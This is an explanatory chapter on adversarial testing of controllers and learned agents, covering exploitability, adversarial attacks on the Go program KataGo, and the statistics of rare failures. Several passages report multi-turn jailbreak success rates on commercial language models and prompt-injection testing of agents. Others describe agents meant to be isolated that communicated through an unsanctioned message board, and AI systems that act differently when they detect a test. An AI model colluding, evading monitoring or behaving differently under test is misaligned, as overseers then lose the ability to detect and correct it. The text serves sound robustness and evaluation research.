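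Adaptation within a conversation also matters for commercial models. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an attacker model reads each reply before trying again. When they counted only the first attempt, attacks succeeded 0 to 1 percent of the time, so a single-attempt test could hardly distinguish a strong defender from a weak one.

Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Single-prompt attacks succeeded between 2.19 and 64.91 percent of the time, depending on the model. When the attacker could adapt over several turns, the range was 7.89 to 88.30 percent, so the most resistant model held up fairly well. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that the two kinds of test ranked the models differently. A company that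 chose a model by its single-prompt score could therefore pick one that does worse than others against a persistent attacker.

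## Testing the assumptions and the finished controller

A single-prompt score is based on the assumption that an attacker gives up after one message. Guarantees for cars, robots and software agents also depend on assumptions, which a reviewer can examine before looking at any test scores.

The table lists ten of the assumptions. In the last column, "proof" means an engineer can establish the assumption by calculation or by design. "Refutation only" means tests can expose a false assumption but can't confirm a true one. "Declaration" means somebody has to decide, and take responsibility if the decision turns out wrong.

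| Assumption | What depends on it | How to test it | How a violation shows | Best support available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model contains the true dynamics | Safety values, safe sets and filters | Compare predictions with measurements, and search for inputs that make the model err | Prediction errors larger than the model allows | Refutation only |
| The opponent stays within its action bound | Every worst-case guarantee | Measure what the opponent's hardware or permissions allow | An action outside the bound | Proof where physics or software enforces the limit, otherwise refutation only |
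| The failure set is right | The meaning of "safe" | Ask the people affected, and review injuries, complaints and near misses | Harm while the safety margin is still positive | Declaration |
| The model includes every player, and they do not collude | Nash equilibria and most learning results | List everyone who can act, log the channels between them, and train test opponents as a team | Supposedly separate players coordinate | Refutation only |
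| The order of play and the players' information are as assumed | The value of the game, and Stackelberg outcomes | Check Isaacs's condition, measure delays, and find out what the opponent can read | The opponent responds to something it should not yet know | Proof that the order is irrelevant, refutation only for information |
| An equilibrium exists, and the other side plays the same one where that matters | Nash policies in general-sum games | Compute all the equilibria if possible, and compare the other side's behaviour with each | Both cars wait, or both go | Proof of existence, refutation only for the shared choice |
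| The data are rich enough | Convergence of learned models and policies | Check how much the data vary in every direction | Several different models fit equally well | Proof, for data already collected |
| The opponent changes no faster than assumed | Any bound learned from past behaviour | Make a test opponent switch at the worst moment | New data contradict the learned range | Refutation only |
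| The approximation error is bounded | Learned safety values and near-equilibrium claims | Check the Isaacs equation at every state, or train new opponents | Failure from a state that the controller rated safe | Proof for small systems, otherwise refutation only |
| The computation finishes in time | Run-time filters | Analyse the longest possible running time, and test under full load | Late or missing decisions | Proof on dedicated hardware, otherwise refutation only |

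Some of these proofs cover less than they seem to. An engineer can verify persistent excitation only in data already recorded. Solving the coupled Riccati equations shows that an equilibrium exists for the cost functions the designer chose, but the driver in the next lane may have a different one.

The violations also differ in how much warning they give. Time stamps reveal a late decision, and an adaptive controller can detect when no opponent strategy fits its data any more. If the leading car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 8, the first sign may be the collision. A wrong failure set may leave no trace in the controller's records, because the margin never turned negative, so somebody has to look for evidence of it outside the system.

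### Searching for violations

Random inputs are a poor test of a dynamics model because they may rarely reach the situations where the model is wrong. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes a more aggressive search for errors in sequence models trained on a board game. An attacker plays only legal moves, chosen to make the model continue with an illegal one. One version chooses the move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. Another chooses the move that most distorts the board position decoded from the model's internal state. A single illegal continuation shows that the model has not learned the rules correctly.

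An engineer can test a vehicle model in the same way, by searching for the permitted manoeuvre with the largest prediction error. Baheri and Wei's check of the Markov assumption for a software agent is one-sided in the same way.

An opponent may be able to take away some of the controller's own options, for example by blocking a lane or locking an account. Designers can easily forget this when setting the action bound, since they usually ask what the opponent can do to the shared state. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests this kind of attack on agents that learned by playing against copies of themselves. In Leduc, a very small version of poker, an ordinarily trained player scored −0.58 when an adversary removed some of its actions. Further training under the attack lowered scores to about −2.7. Practising with random actions missing helped a little in one version and not at all in another.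 Tests of a fallback policy that needs the brakes should therefore include an opponent that attacks the brakes.

Collusion is less of a problem for a worst-case analysis that treats all the other players as one adversary. Bahati and colleagues did this with two human drivers, and the resulting safe set was empty. A designer who instead relies on the players acting separately needs evidence that they can't coordinate, and the absence of an official channel is weak evidence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found for the evaluation group METR that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

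### Training an opponent against the frozen controller

A controller can be weak even when every assumption about the outside world holds, because its learned policy may approximate the equilibrium poorly. The direct test is to freeze the controller and train an opponent to beat it. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for poker programs, explains that freezing makes the controller part of the opponent's environment, so the opponent faces an ordinary learning problem with one decision-maker. This makes the test much easier to run.

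The result of a perfect test of this kind is the controller's exploitability. If J(u, d) is the controller's cost and V is the value of the zero-sum game, the exploitability of policy u is

E(u) = max over d of J(u, d) − V

This number is never negative, and it is zero exactly when u guarantees the value of the game. For games with more players or other goals, *ApproxED* (2023) defines exploitability as how much players could gain by changing only their own strategies. This gain is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

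In Isaacs's battleship game, for example, a ship that moves left with probability 0.6 has an exploitability of 0.1, because the bomber can hit it 60 percent of the time instead of 50 by aiming left. If the tester's bomber has learned to aim right, it hits only 40 percent of the time, and a careless tester might conclude that the ship does better than the theory allows.

Finding the best opponent is difficult in large games because an exact answer requires going through the entire game tree, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) note in *Approximate Exploitability*. They replaced the exact best response with one learned through search and reinforcement learning. In small games, where they could compare the two, the learned response converged to the exact one. Poker researchers also use local best response, a method that takes less computation. It looks one action ahead and assumes that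 nobody bets again for the rest of the hand.

The value of a test depends on the quality of the opponent. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), which concerns programs for a board game about alliances, some test opponents judged positions with a function learned from human games. That function was inaccurate for games against the program under test, so the attacks were weak. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) reduces the risk of a weak opponent by training three with different methods and starting points, then reporting the strongest. A tester who does this should measure the strongest opponent again in fresh games, because the highest of several noisy scores is probably inflated by luck.

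When the controller is adaptive, the tester should freeze only the learning rule, let the controller keep learning, and let the opponent play long sequences without a reset. In the matrix game where the optimizer earned 900, it used the first half only to build up misleading records in the learner's memory, so a tester who cleared that memory every few rounds would never have seen the attack.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to bad play

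Go shows how much a best-response test can find. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Before each move it searches many possible continuations, and its strength depends largely on the number of search steps, called visits.

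Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze a KataGo network and trained an adversary against it. The adversary could not see the network's weights, but it could run the network on any position, and it did this during its own search to predict KataGo's replies. It started against old versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough.

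The first adversary was trained with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, then ended the game while ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule forbidding such passes and repeated the attack.

The new adversary instead lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring, a danger that KataGo does not detect in time. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search, and 1,007 of 1,052 games when the program used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which it is far stronger than the best human players. Against the unpatched version, the adversary won more than 97 percent of games at a superhuman setting and still won 72 percent at ten million visits.

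If each side plays black half the time, the value of the game is a 50 percent win rate by symmetry. A 97 percent win rate against KataGo therefore means its exploitability was at least 47 percentage points.

The adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. Timbers and colleagues had meanwhile beaten a replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, in 65 percent of games at 800 visits, so vulnerability was not unique to KataGo. The ring attack also worked on other strong programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

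This was a surprise because idealised self-play converges to an equilibrium, which nobody can exploit. It is also unusually clear evidence that the approximation failed, because the rules of Go fix the dynamics, the legal moves, the number of players, the order of play and what counts as losing, so most rows of the assumptions table hold by construction. A learned controller on the road can have the same weakness while the other assumptions fail too.

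### What happened to the defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new attackers against each defended program.

KataGo's developer had already tried one of these defenses. From December 2022, a small share of the program's practice games started from hand-written positions that contained the ring. The resulting program defended well against the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues retrained the adversary, and it won again with a slightly different ring. They also found a new weakness, the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could recapture one, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. The developer added positions from these attacks to KataGo's training, but another retrained adversary beat the May 2024 version.

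The researchers' own defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, the adversary looked for a new attack and the program then learned to resist it. KataGo's convolutional network evaluates the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. For their last defence, Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly.

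| Defence | Attack | Program's visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
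| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and so did more search. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the researchers' plain-language summary, reports that the attacker that won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits won only 27 percent at 65,536. But the attacks still took relatively little computing power. The newly trained attacker in the table used less than 5 percent of what had gone into the program it beat, and the gift attack used about 6 percent.

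Any one fixed attack was easy to stop, and the program produced by the nine rounds beat all eight earlier attackers. The variants look nearly the same to a person, who can learn one defence and apply it to all of them, but the programs evidently learned each ring as a separate case. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program explores little when its opponent has the same strengths and blind spots. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program adapt while an attacker is still probing it. Adapting during an attack would expose the program to the manipulation of learners described earlier.

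*ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network mixing both designs greatly reduced the average success rate of a ring attack, which had been 70 percent. Tseng and colleagues describe that design as more robust but still vulnerable.

### Where Go stands in 2026

Two reports from the summer of 2026 show why playing strength and exploitability need separate tests. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one, according to *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026). Shin started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. After losing the first game heavily, Shin won the second by simplifying the opening and guarding the lead, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). Shin won through strong conventional play and still needed the two-stone advantage.

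A month later Ke Jie, another of the world's leading players, described the opposite approach in a livestream. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), Ke said that a person can now beat the best programs by pretending to be hopeless at the game and playing chaotic moves, which the program follows until it collapses. He said this works even if the human gives the program a nine-stone head start.

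If that is right, the same kind of program is around two stones stronger than the best human in normal play and more than nine stones weaker against someone who knows the trick. Ke's livestream remark is much weaker evidence than a thousand counted games, and he did not present it as a controlled test. But it fits everything that Wang, Tseng and their colleagues measured, and it suggests that the weakness has persisted through ten years of progress since DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

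### Why a failed attack proves little

A trained opponent is one member of the set of all possible opponents, and the largest gain within a set can't be smaller than the gain of one member. For any opponent d,

J(u, d) − V ≤ E(u)

Every attack gives a lower bound on exploitability, but the bound is informative only if the attack succeeds. A failed attack gives a bound of zero or less, and exploitability is never negative. The failure is evidence of low exploitability only to the extent that this attacker would have found a weakness if there was one.

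In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, the programs from rounds five, six and eight held up well against the attackers trained to beat them, and a tester who stopped there would have called them robust. The attacker from round nine then beat all three, even with large amounts of search. The earlier attackers had got stuck during training. Wu and colleagues' figure of 0.11 for the robot that trained with its safety filter is also only a lower bound.

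Testers can check whether a failed attack is good evidence that a controller is robust by running the same attack on a controller with a known flaw. If the attack misses that flaw, its failure elsewhere means little. Reporting how much computing power the attacker had also helps, because others can then check and extend a result such as "no attack found with a tenth of the computing power used in training."

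An upper bound on exploitability requires a proof that covers all allowed opponents, such as a check of the Isaacs equation at every state. Where a proof and an attack are both possible, they bound the true figure from above and below. For learned controllers with many state variables, usually only an attack is possible. *AutoDojo* (2026), which tests software agents against hidden instructions, gives no confidence intervals for its adaptive attacks, on the ground that one success already shows what an attacker can do. The most robust defences in its tests restrict where an agent may get the inputs for its tool calls, instead of trying to recognise malicious text.

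### Counting rare failures

When attacks fail, or when the opponents are ordinary people, the remaining evidence is a count. Suppose a controller fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

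After 150 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 2 percent at 95 percent confidence, which is how the figure for each of Baheri and Wei's language-model controllers was obtained. At the same confidence level, the walking robot's ten clean runs over uneven ground only show that it falls in fewer than 26 percent of such runs. Supporting a failure rate below one in a million takes about three million clean trials, or almost a year of continuous operation at ten seconds per trial. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million.

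A simulator can run three million trials overnight, but the results apply directly only to the simulator. Any claim about the real machine also depends on the assumption in the first row of the assumptions table.

The confidence level is also easy to misuse. It means a controller with a failure rate above 2 percent would pass all 150 trials less than 5 percent of the time. But if a developer tests 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of exactly 2 percent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will pass and be shipped, even though it is no better than the rest. A developer who repairs a controller after a failure also has to restart the trial count.

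Trials with correlated outcomes provide less evidence than independent trials. If a tester runs 150 trials in ten sessions, and the conditions of each session decide whether its 15 trials all succeed or all fail, the tester has only ten independent observations, and the limit is again 26 percent.

### Opponents who choose when to strike

These calculations treat the opponent's behaviour as a random draw. The 1,007 wins in 1,052 games put the Go adversary's true win rate between about 94 and 97 percent, but only for that adversary against that version of KataGo. Earlier games against ordinary players, however many, would not have revealed this weakness, because ordinary players do not build the ring.

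If a controller fails in one situation in a million, random sampling will rarely reveal the failure, but an opponent who can steer the controller into that situation can make it fail at will. Testers should therefore search for bad situations as well as sample typical ones. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for such situations directly, without first training an opponent.

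Timing causes a further problem. The seller who delivers honestly until the first large order will always pass a test of 150 small orders. An honest seller and this dishonest one are equally likely to produce a clean record, so the record can't be used to tell them apart, and the limit of 2 percent doesn't apply to the next order. The trials aren't independent, because the outcome of each depends on a plan that covers all of them.

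The system under test may also behave differently if it can tell a test from real use, in which case the results are not a random sample of its normal behaviour. Monitoring during real use could catch such a change, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make monitoring possible appear to be weakening, based on tests before deployment.

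Random inspections during real use help against an opponent who waits for the test to end before cheating, provided nobody can tell which interactions are being inspected. A buyer who inspects 10 percent of orders has a 95 percent chance of catching a seller who cheats on 29 orders, but only a 10 percent chance of catching one who cheats once. Inspections can therefore work against an opponent who profits from many small violations. When a single violation would be intolerable, the buyer needs a safeguard such as escrow, which limits the damage whatever the seller intends.
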